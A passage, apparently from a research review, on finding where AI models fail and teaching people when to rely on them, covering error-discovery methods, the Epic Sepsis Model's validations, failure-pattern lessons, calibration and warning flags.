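Unlike a ranking by error ratio, this method requires a gain over what people already do. Suppose a model is right on 10 of 50 X-rays and radiologists working alone are right on 40. If the radiologists currently follow the model on all 50, advice to ignore it gains 30 correct decisions. If they already ignore it, the same advice gains nothing, although the group of X-rays has the same coverage and error ratio in both cases. The method can also find regions where people should use the model more, which a list of the model's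 errors cannot show.

The search adds one region at a time. In each round, it tries both kinds of advice, starting from 100 possible centres. It adjusts the centre, radius and weights to increase the gain, and penalises regions that break the limits on size and agreement. It keeps the better candidate if the gain is large enough, then recalculates the remaining gain before the next round. Where regions overlap, the majority advice applies. Outside all regions, people carry on as before.

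A language model first writes a description of a region from 15 cases inside it and five outside. The algorithm then looks for counterexamples, the outside case that best fits the description and the inside case that fits it worst, and asks for a new description that accounts for them. In the paper's example, the first description of a set of road photos was highways at night in various kinds of weather. The captions had never mentioned that the highways were empty. A counterexample showing a busy city street at night helped the language model identify this, and its next descriptions were of clear, uncongested highways.

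### How well automated methods find known failures

Mozannar and colleagues tested whether their algorithm could find the regions where simulated people and models had been given strengths and weaknesses. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match and random grouping scores about 0, it scored 0.17 for exam questions, 0.07 for everyday photos and 0.02 for road photos. These scores are low, though mostly better than those of the alternatives. In a separate test with real models, they calculated how many errors a team would make if it followed the advice perfectly. On road photos, the team would have been wrong 17.8% of the time, compared with 18.9% for DOMINO, a rival method. On exam questions, a much simpler clustering method did just as well.

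Stringham and colleagues compared four methods on failures they already knew about, which were topics with an error ratio above 0.5. Two of the methods prompt a language model. "Direct" shows it all the cases the tested model got wrong and asks what they have in common, and "D5" asks it how the wrong cases differ from the right ones. The other two methods use embeddings. IntegrAI was adapted to look only for model failures, and "Mapper Graphs" merges overlapping clusters when that increases coverage multiplied by error ratio.

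Another language model, o3-mini, scored how closely the descriptions matched each known failure, from 1 (no match) through 3 (moderate) to 5 (perfect). Only the closest match for each known failure counted. A person who checked the scores for the Direct method agreed with them closely. The last column is a simple average of the paper's results.

| Method | Range across seven sets of model errors | Average |
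|---|---|---|
| Direct | 2.86 to 4.47 | 3.6 |
| Mapper Graphs (six sets) | 1.67 to 4.53 | 3.2 |
| D5 | 2.40 to 3.43 | 3.0 |
| IntegrAI | 2.40 to 3.13 | 2.9 |

Stringham and colleagues read the descriptions themselves and found that those rated 4 were usually detailed enough to teach, while those rated 3 often left out something important and could mislead. By that standard, most of the results were not good enough. Giving the methods the model's written reasoning along with its errors helped in some cases and hurt in others.

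Even the Direct method's lead calls for some caution, because the scores credit a method for finding known failures but don't penalise it for adding false ones. Direct also uses only the cases the model got wrong. If most of the questions in a test are long, most of the errors will be on long questions too, and a language model given only the errors may report that the tested model struggles with long questions. Counting right and wrong outputs among the long questions would reveal the mistake.

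People make similar mistakes when they interpret clusters. In *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023) showed groups of photos to 15 computer science students. In each group, a model had often failed to detect an object such as a giraffe or a train. Some groups came from DOMINO or another discovery method, PlaneSpot, and others were random selections of the model's errors. The students wrote 180 descriptions of where they thought the model did badly. The researchers found enough matching photos to test 136 of these, and counted a description as correct if the model's accuracy on those photos was at least 20 percentage points below its accuracy on the object in general.

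| Source of the photos | Correct descriptions |
|---|---|
| Random errors | 35% |
| PlaneSpot | 49% |
| DOMINO | 73% |

Only DOMINO was significantly better than random errors. Groups with a clear theme were no more reliable. When the students' description fitted at least 15 of the 20 photos they saw, it was correct 60% of the time, about the same as for the two discovery methods overall. These methods look for errors, so they may pick out the few snowy photos on which a model fails and leave out the many on which it succeeds. The viewer then wrongly concludes that the model generally fails on snowy photos. Three students looked at each group, and they did not all describe the same thing for 75% of the groups from the discovery methods.

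The remedy is to test each description by collecting new cases that fit it and counting the model's errors among them. Some recent methods automate part of this. In *GH-ESD* (2025), a language model proposes failure patterns, and a second model that can interpret images checks them against particular parts of the pictures.

Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026) argue in *CB-SLICE* that a language model describing clusters of another model's errors has no access to the reasons for those errors, so it may give a plausible but wrong explanation. Their method works with models that first estimate features people can understand, such as whether a skin lesion is asymmetrical, and then base the diagnosis on those features. It finds the features that most affect the wrong diagnoses, groups the errors by the model's estimates of those features, and names the features that define each group.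 In their tests, it recovered known biases better than earlier methods.

This works only if the developer built the model that way, which rules out most language models. CB-SLICE also groups only the errors, so someone still has to check how often the model is right on similar cases. It ranks groups partly by how similar their members are, but the experiment by Johnson and colleagues suggests similarity is a poor guide to whether a pattern is real.

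Another 2026 project, *ErrorMap and ErrorAtlas*, used a language model to sort errors from 35 public datasets into a general list of the ways language models fail. This list can suggest groups of errors to look for, but an institution needs its own cases to find out which ones matter in its work.

### A sepsis model that did worse than its developer reported

The Epic Sepsis Model shows how much people can learn about a model from local cases. It estimates each hospital patient's risk of sepsis, a severe reaction to infection that doctors need to treat quickly. Epic Systems, which sells medical records software, developed the model using 405,000 patient encounters, according to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. Hundreds of American hospitals adopted the model.

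In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021), Wong, Otles and colleagues tested Epic's model on 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital. The model gave a higher score to a patient who developed sepsis than to one who did not 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Epic had reported 76–83% on this measure, called the area under the curve (AUC). The model generated alerts for 18% of all hospitalized patients and still missed 67% of those with sepsis.

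University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* traces the gap to how Epic labelled its data. Epic identified sepsis from billing codes, which hospitals use inconsistently, and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The model therefore learned to predict the sepsis that doctors had recognised, at the time they recognised it, and a larger dataset with the same labels would not have fixed this. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but that its definition of sepsis was not the one that matters to patients.

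University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) reports later research that grouped the model's predictions by when it made them. The AUC was 87% across the whole hospital stay for 77,000 adults. It fell to 62% when the researchers counted only predictions from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and to 53% for those from before anyone had ordered a blood culture. The model did well once doctors already suspected sepsis, but it was little better than guessing earlier, when a warning would have been most useful. Grouping predictions by time showed this more clearly than grouping them by age or diagnosis would have.

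Epic released a second version in 2022, and Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) found in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* that it was much better. Across four health systems and 227,091 hospital encounters, its AUC ranged from 82% to 92%, and it fell only slightly when they counted only predictions made before clinicians showed signs of suspecting sepsis. But the results differed between hospitals, even though each had adjusted the model to its own past patients. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, Michigan needed an alert threshold of 14, while Emory Healthcare in Atlanta needed one of 37. Michigan would have missed more patients if it had used Emory's threshold. At these thresholds, between 74% and 87% of the patients who triggered an alert did not have sepsis.

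The headline figures also leave out some patients. The second version cannot make reliable predictions in the first hour without a blood count, so the researchers excluded patients who met the sepsis criteria before one was available. These patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases at Michigan. A hospital that read only the AUC would not know that the model was not useful for them.

The way an evaluator counts predictions can also hide failures. In the preprint *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) evaluated the second version in two ways on 31,951 hospital stays. When they used only each patient's highest score before sepsis began, the AUC was 86%. When they counted every score separately, it was 62%. A nurse looking at a score doesn't know whether it will be the patient's highest, so the lower figure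 is closer to how well the model works for her.

### Failures that the test cases don't contain

Stringham and colleagues point out that no method of grouping can find a failure that never occurs in the test data. A kind of case that makes up 0.1% of a hospital's work has a 37% chance of being absent from 1,000 randomly chosen cases, and will probably appear only once or twice otherwise. Yet a hospital with 100,000 cases a year would see about 100 of them. Asking experienced staff which rare cases worry them and searching the archives for examples takes less work than finding such cases by random sampling.

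Some failures don't appear in past records because the situation that causes them has not happened yet. In April 2020, a few weeks after admitting its first COVID-19 patient, the University of Michigan paused the sepsis alerts because nurses said there were too many. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* suggests that the new mix of patients may have made the model less accurate, though it adds that even accurate alerts can be disruptive when so many patients are seriously ill. Whatever the cause, records from 2019 could not have revealed a problem with COVID-19 patients. Finding such failures, or ones introduced by a model update, depends on monitoring the model after people start using it.

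Other failures stay hidden because nobody recorded the right answer. The 2026 validation of the sepsis model counted patients as having sepsis only if they eventually had a culture taken and received antibiotics. If doctors and the model both missed a case and the patient never got treatment, the validation counted the model's low score as correct. Court records similarly don't show what defendants jailed until trial would have done if released. To find errors that the model shares with the staff, someone has to review a sample of cases that raised no suspicion at the time.

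A computer can also write new test questions for language models. *ProbeLLM* (2026) starts from existing benchmark questions, generates new ones to look for further failures, and groups the failures it finds. It exposed many errors in both commercial and openly available models. A hospital could use the same approach to test a model on drug combinations missing from the hospital's records, if a pharmacist checked the answers. But generated questions can't show how common a failure is, because the coverage and error ratio depend on which questions the computer generates.

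## Teaching people where a model fails

An institution that has found a model's failure patterns can describe them to its staff, so they don't have to discover them one mistake at a time. How well this works depends partly on the kinds of errors the model makes.

### Errors that are easy to learn

In *Beyond Accuracy*, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) call the line between the cases a model gets right and those it gets wrong its error boundary. According to the summary of their study by Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023) in *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior*, people found it easiest to work with models whose errors were consistent and simple to describe. An error pattern is simple if one or two features define it, and consistent if the model fails on nearly all cases with those features.

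Suppose a hospital is choosing between two models and tests each on 1,000 scans. The first model gets all 50 scans from an old machine wrong and the rest right. The second makes 40 errors with no visible pattern, so it is more accurate. But staff who know that the first model fails on the old machine's scans can read those themselves. If they get 80% of them right, the hospital reaches 99% accuracy with the first model. With the second, staff can't tell when to doubt the model, and accuracy stays at 96% if they always follow it.

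The benefit also depends on how consistently the model fails. If the first model failed on a random half of 100 scans from the old machine, staff who read all 100 themselves would get 80 right instead of 50, and overall accuracy would be 98%. They would gain less because they would also be replacing 50 correct outputs with their own readings.

There is little research on teaching people where a model fails. *Navigating AI Errors* (2026), in the proceedings of the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society, notes that few earlier studies had compared different patterns of AI errors, even though a team's performance depends on people detecting errors and understanding how the system behaves.

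Repairing a known model failure can be difficult. Cabrera and colleagues say that repairs often need expensive new training data, and that developers report fixing one problem only to see the model start failing elsewhere. A hospital or court that buys its model usually can't retrain it at all, but it can tell staff about a failure right away.

### Notes beside the cases a model gets wrong

Cabrera and colleagues tested such warnings on 225 people from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Each person labelled 30 items, either judging whether hotel reviews were genuine, identifying what satellite images showed, or identifying birds. A third worked alone, a third saw an AI's answers, and a third saw the same answers with notes about where the AI was weak.

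The researchers told people the AI was 90% accurate. But they had made up its answers, and 73% were right, because the researchers had fit two groups of difficult cases into a short session.

| Cases | AI right | Hotel reviews | Satellite images | Birds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 in group 1 | 40% | Under 50 words | Clouds and glaciers | Cactus wrens and house wrens |
| 5 in group 2 | 20% | More than three exclamation marks | Meadows and golf courses | Red-bellied and red-headed woodpeckers |
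| 20 others | 95% | Any | Any | Any |

Notes appeared only beside the ten cases in the two groups. For reviews, a note gave the AI's accuracy on that type of review. For images and birds, it showed how often the AI confused the two categories.

People with notes did better than people with no AI by about 14 percentage points on reviews and 8 on birds. These appear to be the hotel-review and bird results that Vaccaro and colleagues contrasted. If so, the successful pairs in that comparison had notes. On satellite images, neither kind of help made a significant difference, because people working alone were already right about 90% of the time and people with the AI spotted its errors unprompted.

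Overall accuracy was not significantly higher with notes than with the AI's answers alone in any of the three tasks. The experiment had only about 25 people in each group, so it could easily have missed a modest benefit, but it is not good evidence that adding notes to an existing AI raises overall accuracy.

The notes helped most clearly with woodpeckers. People working alone could tell the two species apart fairly well. People who saw the AI's answers did significantly worse because they followed its mistakes, but those who also saw the notes did about as well as people without AI. The notes undid the harm because participants already knew how to tell the birds apart, and because the note named the two species the AI confused, which pointed them to the likely alternative.

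Cabrera and colleagues also found signs that notes made people follow the AI more on the 20 cases the notes didn't cover, where it was nearly always right. Someone who notices eight errors in 30 cases has reason to doubt the AI on all of them. If the notes account for seven of those errors, only one remains in the other 20 cases, so the AI looks trustworthy there. On those 20 reviews, people using the AI without notes beat people working without the AI by roughly 14 points, and people using it with notes beat them by roughly 21. The researchers consider this the more consistent of the two effects, but they report no significant difference on these cases between people with and without notes in any task.

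On fake reviews, notes did not help people correct the AI's errors. Cabrera and colleagues suggest that participants knew the AI was probably wrong but didn't know whether to override it. A review is either genuine or fake, so the opposite of a wrong answer is always right. Anyone who always chose the opposite of the AI's answer when a note warned of errors would have been right on four of the five reviews with many exclamation marks and three of the five short ones. But people working alone were right only about 55% of the time, so they couldn't tell from the review itself whether the AI had made a mistake. A note saying "choose the opposite answer" would have been easier to act on, though if a developer found a group of reviews that the model usually got wrong, it would be simpler to reverse the model's answers in software.

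The made-up errors were also much more concentrated than real ones tend to be. The two groups accounted for a third of the cases but contained seven of the AI's eight errors (88% coverage), with an error ratio of 2.3. In their school mathematics test, Stringham and colleagues found only one pattern worth teaching for GPT-4o, and it covered 11% of the model's errors. Notes on a real model will usually cover a much smaller share of its errors than the notes in this study did.

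Notes did not significantly change people's ratings of how far they trusted the AI or how helpful it was, so a satisfaction survey would not show whether notes were working. People with notes improved by about 18 points over the 30 reviews and 9 over the 30 birds. On reviews, they started no better than people without notes. This exploratory analysis suggests that people need practice before they can use a warning.

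### Lessons before the work starts

People can also be trained before they start working with a model. In a 2022 study described in their later paper, Mozannar and colleagues showed people examples from regions where a simulated AI did much worse or much better than a person, and asked them to describe each region in their own words. Only half of the participants described the regions accurately. Those who did performed significantly better afterwards, but they may have been more able or more careful to begin with.

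For the 2023 study, they therefore had a computer write the descriptions, using the IntegrAI method. All participants who worked with the AI first saw a summary of what it did, what data it had learned from, and how accurate it and people were on average and on certain kinds of case. Some then took a series of lessons, one for each region:

1. The participant answers an example from the region, with the AI's answer available.
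2. The participant finds out whether their own answer and the AI's were right.
3. The participant reads a description of the region, advice to use or ignore the AI there, and figures for how well people and the AI do, and can look through more examples.

At the end, participants repeated the lessons they had got wrong. Separately, during the work, some participants saw a region's description and the advice beside the AI's answer whenever a case fell in that region.

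In one task, people said whether a blurred road photo contained a traffic light. In the other, they answered multiple-choice exam questions while seeing GPT-3.5's answer and a one-sentence explanation.

| Condition | Traffic lights | Exam questions |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 79.0% | 72.9% |
| Person alone | 78.5% | 52.8% |
| Person with AI, no lessons | 77.2% | 75.0% |
| … after lessons | 82.6% | 74.4% |
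| … with recommendations only | 81.4% | 69.8% |
| … after lessons, with recommendations | 79.9% | 73.7% |
| … after practice and feedback, no descriptions | 80.4% | Not tested |

On traffic lights, lessons raised accuracy by 5.4 percentage points (the paper's introduction gives 5.2), and people also answered faster. The gain in accuracy was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons (*p* = 0.042). It is less clear whether the descriptions caused it. People who only practised with feedback on regions from the rival method DOMINO scored 80.4%, which was not a significant improvement. Mozannar and colleagues conclude that familiarity with the task can't explain the whole effect of the lessons. But the two trained groups differ by only 2.2 points, which could easily be chance with about 50 people in each.

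Lessons made no difference on exam questions. Recommendations without lessons lowered accuracy by about five points and added six seconds to each question, but the drop in accuracy was only weakly significant (corrected *p* = 0.10), and the same kind of recommendation did no harm on traffic lights. When recommendations were added to the traffic-light lessons, people evidently noticed them, pressing the "use AI" button for 66.5% of photos instead of 25.5%, but were slightly less accurate.

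Mozannar and colleagues offer two explanations for the result on exam questions. First, the AI was 20 points better than people working alone, so there were few questions where people would do better by ignoring it. Second, GPT-3.5's responses sometimes contained obvious signs of trouble, such as a statement that the question did not contain enough information to answer, and people need little training to be suspicious of those.

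### Knowing that a model is wrong without knowing the answer

Stringham and colleagues suspected that team accuracy was the wrong way to measure whether the teaching worked. They repeated the lessons on exam questions, with the same descriptions of GPT-3.5's strengths and weaknesses, but asked people only whether they would use the AI for each question, which didn't require knowing the answer.

The study was meant to use online workers, but most of those in a pilot gave nonsensical reasons or misunderstood the task. The 20 participants were instead doctoral students in language technology and their friends. Each judged 20 questions, took the lessons, and judged the same 20 again in a different order. Eighteen of the 20 participants improved. The average improvement was large for a study of this kind (0.88 standard deviations) and would be very unlikely to arise by chance (*p* = 0.0009).

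The study had no control group, so some of the improvement may come from seeing the questions twice. The scoring also favoured people who had taken the lessons, because five of the questions fitted none of the taught patterns and the correct answer was to recognise this. People scored 0% on these questions before the lessons, when they had no patterns to compare them with, and 63% afterwards. If these questions made up a quarter of the test, that change would add about 16 points to the average score. The reported improvement was 11 points for people with graduate training in computer science and 20 for the others, so most of it may come from those five questions.

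People also applied some descriptions too widely. After being taught that the AI did well on "questions related to sociology", people apparently assumed the same of questions about moral scenarios, and their accuracy on those fell from 64% to 12%. They also seem to have applied a warning about quantitative calculations to questions on statistics and machine learning, where their accuracy also fell. Nearly all the subjects on which accuracy improved were ones the descriptions mentioned by name.

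Even if the lessons taught people to anticipate failures, team accuracy might not rise. Stringham and colleagues did not measure team accuracy themselves, and the comparison is with the 2023 experiment. Suppose a model gets 40 right out of 100 exam questions of a certain kind. Before the lesson, a student expects the model to get them all right, so her prediction is correct 40 times. Afterwards she expects it to get them all wrong, so her prediction is correct 60 times. But now she has to answer the questions herself, and if she also gets 40 right, the pair is as accurate as before.

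The correction rate, *c*, combines two abilities:

> *c* = share of wrong outputs the person rejects × share of those the person then answers correctly

Lessons about failure patterns aim to increase the share of wrong outputs that people notice. If someone rejects 60% of wrong outputs but can answer only a third of those questions themselves, they correct 20% of the wrong outputs. Doubling the share they can answer, perhaps by giving them a textbook, would help as much as doubling the share they notice.

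Ignoring the model throughout a group pays only if the person's own accuracy there, *h*, is higher than the model's. In terms of the error ratio, this means

> error ratio > (1 − *h*) / *h*

A specialist who is right 80% of the time should ignore the model once the error ratio passes 0.25. People working alone on the exam questions were right 53% of the time, so they should ignore it only once the ratio passes 0.89. If they used Stringham and colleagues' threshold of 0.5, they would ignore a model that is right two-thirds of the time and lose about 14 percentage points of accuracy.

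This can't fully explain the 2023 result, since IntegrAI looks for regions where its advice should improve on what people already do. Poor descriptions may have contributed, as Stringham and colleagues argue. But their distinction is useful to anyone running such lessons. A lesson needs improving if people still can't anticipate failures after it. People who can anticipate failures but don't make better decisions need a way to find the right answer, such as a reference work, another test or a more knowledgeable colleague.

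### Practice at finding errors

Another approach is to make people look for mistakes. He, Bharos and Gadiraju (2024), in *To Err Is AI!*, tried this at Delft University of Technology with 234 people who judged whether hotel reviews were genuine. For each review, participants gave their own answer, then saw the AI's answer with the ten words that had influenced it most, and answered again. They judged ten reviews this way, did an exercise, and judged ten more. The AI was right on 80% of the reviews both before and after the exercise.

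In the exercise, participants "debugged" the AI on eight reviews. They said whether its answer was right, corrected any highlighting they thought was misleading, and then found out what they had missed. The AI was wrong on half of the reviews, a proportion the researchers chose to encourage a critical attitude. A control group judged eight ordinary reviews without feedback.

| | Before the exercise | After |
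|---|---|---|
| Final answers right | 67% | 63% |
| Switched to the AI when it was right and they had been wrong | 38% | 30% |
| Kept their own answer when it was right and the AI was wrong | 64% | 61% |

People followed the AI's good advice less often after the exercise and were no better at resisting its bad advice. Use of good advice fell most, from 43% to 29%, among those who saw the AI's worst failures first. He and colleagues conclude that a bad first impression may lead people to underuse an AI.

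The evidence for harm is weaker than it looks. The fall in accuracy was significant in a follow-up test, but most of the other changes were not. The change from the first ten reviews to the last ten also did not differ significantly between the four groups, including the control group, so tiredness may explain some of it. Participants took an average of 51 minutes, compared with the 30 the researchers had expected.

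Still, it is easy to see why the exercise did not help. Across the study, people estimated that the AI was right on fewer than six reviews in ten, when it was right on eight in ten, so warnings were less useful to them than encouragement to trust it. The researchers had also chosen at random which of the eight answers would be wrong, so participants could learn that the AI made mistakes but not where to expect them. The physicians in the trial by Qazi and colleagues, who followed planted errors after 20 hours of general training, may have had the same problem.

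### Choosing what to teach

A list of failure patterns ranked by coverage and error ratio is a starting point, but the patterns at the top are not always worth teaching. It is better to estimate how many decisions each one would improve. If people ignore the model on every case in a group, the gain is roughly

> cases in the group × share in which people now follow the model × (*h* − model's accuracy in the group)

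Here is an invented example for a hospital where staff follow the model 90% of the time:

| Pattern | Cases per 1,000 | Model right | Staff right alone | Right decisions gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scans from the old machine | 40 | 50% | 80% | 11 |
| Blurred scans | 100 | 60% | 62% | 2 |
| Patients with a rare implant | 5 | 20% | 90% | 3 |
| Patients under 40 | 60 | 65% | 55% | −5 |

Blurred scans contain the most errors and would come first in a ranking by coverage multiplied by error ratio. But staff are hardly better than the model at reading these scans, so a lesson about them would achieve almost nothing unless it tells staff to repeat the scan. The warning about younger patients would do harm if staff took it as advice to ignore the model. The implant is rare but belongs on the list if the model's errors on those scans are dangerous. The estimates of *h* have to come from cases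 that staff read without the model, and these estimates will be rough for small groups.

No experiment described here varied the number of patterns taught to test how many people can use. Cabrera and colleagues taught two. Mozannar and colleagues found ten regions for traffic lights, where lessons helped, and taught seven for exam questions, where they did not, but the tasks differed in too many other ways for the comparison to show much about the effect of the number. Cabrera and colleagues recommend limiting notes to common or serious failures, because people start to ignore warnings that appear constantly. It is sensible to start with the two or three patterns that would improve decisions most and add another only if it would clearly help. Showing a note beside a case when it applies saves people from remembering it, but only if the software can recognise the pattern reliably.

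A warning should be specific enough for two colleagues to agree on whether a case fits it, as with "scans from the machine in room 4" rather than "complex cases". It also helps to name the nearest cases that the warning does not cover, because people in Stringham and colleagues' study applied the descriptions to neighbouring subjects as well.

A note should also say whether the model tends to miss problems or raise false alarms. *Automation Error Bias, Trust, and Dependence Behaviors* (2026) found that people in a simulated drone task acted on an aid's alarms more readily when it tended to miss hazards than when it tended to raise false alarms. They relied on its silence more readily when it tended to raise false alarms. A radiologist told only that the software is "unreliable on dense tissue" does not know whether to doubt its marks or the absence of marks.

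The hospital in the example might write:

> On scans from the machine in room 4, the software misses about half of all fractures. Its marks are usually right, but if it marks nothing, read the whole scan yourself before you look at its report. This does not apply to the newer machine in room 5, where the software is right 97% of the time.

The last sentence matters because people who hear only about failures may start to doubt the model everywhere, as those in the Delft exercise may have done. For the same reason, trainers who use many failures as examples should tell people how rare failures are in ordinary work.

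Reading such a note is probably not enough. In the traffic-light lessons that helped, people decided first, found out whether they were right, and returned to the cases they had got wrong. Practice should include some cases that nearly fit the pattern, and some that fit it but where the model is right. In a final test on new cases, people should say both whether they would rely on the model and what their own answer is.

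Each note also needs a date and the model version it describes. If an update fixes the fault in room 4, staff who remember the old warning will keep rejecting outputs that are now correct.

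## Showing how likely each output is to be wrong

A warning about one scanner applies to every scan from it, including the ones the software reads correctly. An estimate of how likely each output is to be wrong can be more precise. If the software shows 95% confidence on one scan and 60% on the next, the radiologist knows which to read more carefully, provided the software's confidence tends to be lower when its output is wrong.

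### Class probabilities and recalibration

A model that chooses between fixed options usually calculates a score for each option, then converts the scores into probabilities that add up to 100%. A model for skin lesions might give 70% for a harmless mole, 20% for melanoma and 10% for anything else. Its confidence is the highest of these, 70%. The calculation doesn't ensure that outputs with 70% confidence are right 70% of the time.

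To find out whether they are, a hospital needs past cases with known answers. It sorts the model's outputs into bins by confidence and compares the average confidence in each bin with the accuracy. The expected calibration error (ECE) averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its share of the cases:

> ECE = sum over all bins of (share of cases in the bin) × |average confidence − accuracy|

Suppose 600 of 1,000 outputs have an average confidence of 95% and are right 90% of the time, while the other 400 have an average confidence of 75% and are right 60% of the time. The ECE is 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 15, or 9 percentage points.

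The hospital can often correct much of this without retraining the model. A common method, temperature scaling, divides all the model's scores by one number (the temperature) before converting them into probabilities. The hospital picks the temperature that best fits its past cases. With two options, a temperature of 2 turns 95% confidence into 81%, because it replaces odds of 19 to 1 with their square root, about 4.4 to 1.

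Recalibration corrects the confidence scores but doesn't make the model better at separating its right outputs from its wrong ones. With two options, temperature scaling doesn't change how outputs rank by confidence, so the 100 most doubtful ones are the same as before. A model that was right 90% of the time and gave every output 90% confidence would be perfectly calibrated, but its scores wouldn't help anyone find the errors. The AUC measures how well confidence separates right outputs from wrong ones, here as the chance that a randomly chosen right output has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one.

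### Prediction sets

Software can also show a set of possible answers that contains the right one at a guaranteed rate. The standard method, conformal prediction, works with almost any model that gives probabilities:

1. Collect past cases with known answers that the developer did not use for training.
2. For each case, note the probability that the model gave to the right answer.
3. Find the cutoff that this probability reached in 90% of the cases (in practice very slightly more, to allow for the limited sample).
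4. For each new case, show every option whose probability reaches the cutoff.

If the cutoff is 15%, the software shows "harmless mole or melanoma" for the lesion above. A longer list indicates more uncertainty. In a yes-or-no decision, a list with both answers shows only that the prediction is uncertain.

The guarantee requires new cases to come from the same mix as the past ones, and it applies only on average. A system with 90% coverage overall might cover 94% of 900 common cases and only 54% of 100 rare ones. The hospital can calculate a separate cutoff for a rare disease only if it has enough past cases of it.

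It is less clear that people decide better when they see a range of possibilities. Tundra Space, a directory of clinical studies, lists a trial of a related display, which shows 95% confidence intervals around an AI's predictions. Clinicians will review eight written cases of chest pain or breathlessness to test whether the intervals help them recover from deliberately misleading predictions.

### Confidence from a language model

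A language model produces text in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and calculates a probability for each possible next token. For a multiple-choice question, researchers can read the probabilities of the tokens A, B, C and D. For a short free-text answer, they can show the model its own answer, ask whether it is true or false, and read the probability of "true". Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) used both methods in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*. Some commercial services don't reveal these probabilities, and in a long answer the token probabilities reflect the choice of words as well as the facts.

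Another method is to ask the same question several times, with some randomness in how the model picks its words, and count how often the answers agree. If seven out of ten answers are "ringworm", the agreement is 70%. A person or a second language model has to group the answers by meaning, so that "ringworm" and its medical name, "tinea corporis", count as the same diagnosis. Low agreement suggests that the model is guessing, because a model without a firm basis for its answer tends to give different ones. The method can miss a mistake that the model has learned, since the same wrong answer may turn up all ten times.

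The simplest method is to ask the model how confident it is. Steyvers and colleagues cite research in which this was less accurate than reading the model's internal probabilities. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Moore, 2026) reports a preregistered study in which current models were overconfident on average, more so on hard tasks, but underconfident on the easiest ones. Reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, gave more nuanced estimates. A single temperature can't correct this pattern, because lowering every confidence would worsen the underconfidence on easy tasks.

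Some systems combine several signals of possible error. Tundra Space's *Scalable Clinical Oversight of Large Language Models Via Uncertainty Triangulation* describes a planned Chinese trial in heart disease. The trial would use disagreement between models, inconsistency between repeated answers and a critique of the model's reasoning to decide which diagnoses clinicians should review.

### Unfamiliar cases and confident errors

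Class probabilities add up to 100% even if the right answer isn't among the options. A skin disease model that wasn't trained on a rare disease will divide the 100% among the diseases it was trained on, and may give one of them 95%. Recalibration and prediction sets depend on past cases, so neither protects a hospital against errors when it gets a new machine or its patients suddenly change, as they did at the University of Michigan when COVID-19 arrived.

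A separate check can measure how far a case's embedding is from those of the training cases and warn when the case is unfamiliar. This helps with some failures, but the check can flag an unusual-looking scan that is easy to read, or give no warning about an ordinary-looking scan that shows a rare disease.

Errors made with high confidence are the hardest to deal with, because a warning based on low confidence doesn't flag them. Even with good calibration, about six of every 600 outputs given 99% confidence will be wrong, and users see the same confidence for those six as for the 594 that are right.

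### What a warning flag does

Software can flag any output whose confidence falls below a threshold, instead of showing a number. Suppose a model makes 50 errors in 1,000 cases, and an error detector flags 70% of the errors and 10% of the correct outputs.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Model wrong** | 35 | 15 | 50 |
| **Model right** | 95 | 855 | 950 |
| **Total** | 130 | 870 | 1,000 |

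Only 27% of the flagged cases are errors, but the flags are still useful because a person who checks all 130 sees 70% of the errors. At three minutes a case, this takes six and a half hours, compared with 50 hours for all 1,000 cases.

A flag is a reason to check the output but not to reject it, since 73% of the flagged outputs are right.

When a model makes fewer errors, each flag is less likely to be correct. If the model made only 20 errors in 1,000 cases and the detector worked equally well, it would flag 14 errors and 98 correct outputs, so only one flag in eight would mark a real error.

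People who see many false flags may start to ignore them. With the original figures, for about one person in five, the first five flags they investigate will all be false. Those people may conclude that the detector doesn't work, although it is performing as its developer promised. Even with the improved sepsis model, most patients who triggered an alert did not have sepsis. The hospital can flag fewer outputs to make each flag more credible, but more errors will then go unflagged.

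The opposite danger is that people stop checking the outputs without a flag. Some relaxation is reasonable, since only 1.7% of the unflagged outputs are wrong, compared with 5% of all outputs. But it can cancel the benefit of the detector:

| What the person does | Errors corrected, out of 50 |
|---|---|
| Has no flags, and corrects 40% of all errors | 20 |
| Corrects 60% of flagged errors and 40% of unflagged ones | 27 |
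| Corrects 60% of flagged errors and accepts everything else | 21 |
| Corrects 40% of flagged errors and accepts everything else | 14 |

If people accept every unflagged output, they have to correct more than 57% of the flagged errors (20 of 35) to do better than they did without flags. A missing alert can have a strong effect, as it did on Skitka's students, who missed many of the events that their aid failed to announce. The 15 unflagged errors are also likely to be harder to catch than the flagged ones, because the model was confident about them and few unflagged outputs are wrong.

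### Scores that changed reliance but not accuracy

In *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020) tested whether people make good use of confidence scores. Seventy-two online workers predicted from census data whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. After 20 practice cases, each person judged 40 more. For each one, they gave their own answer, saw information about the model, and then chose between their answer and the model's. They gained five cents for a correct final answer and lost two for a wrong one.

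Half of the participants saw the model's confidence, stated as how many times out of ten it was correct on similar individuals. The confidence was well calibrated. The researchers picked equal numbers of cases from five confidence levels between 50% and 100%, so the model was right in 75% of the cases, a lower rate than in an ordinary sample.

People who saw the model's confidence scores switched to its answer much more often when its confidence was above 80%, while people who didn't see them switched about equally often at every confidence level. The scores had the same effect on participants who had to decide whether to use the model's prediction without seeing the prediction itself. By this measure, the scores clearly improved people's reliance on the model.

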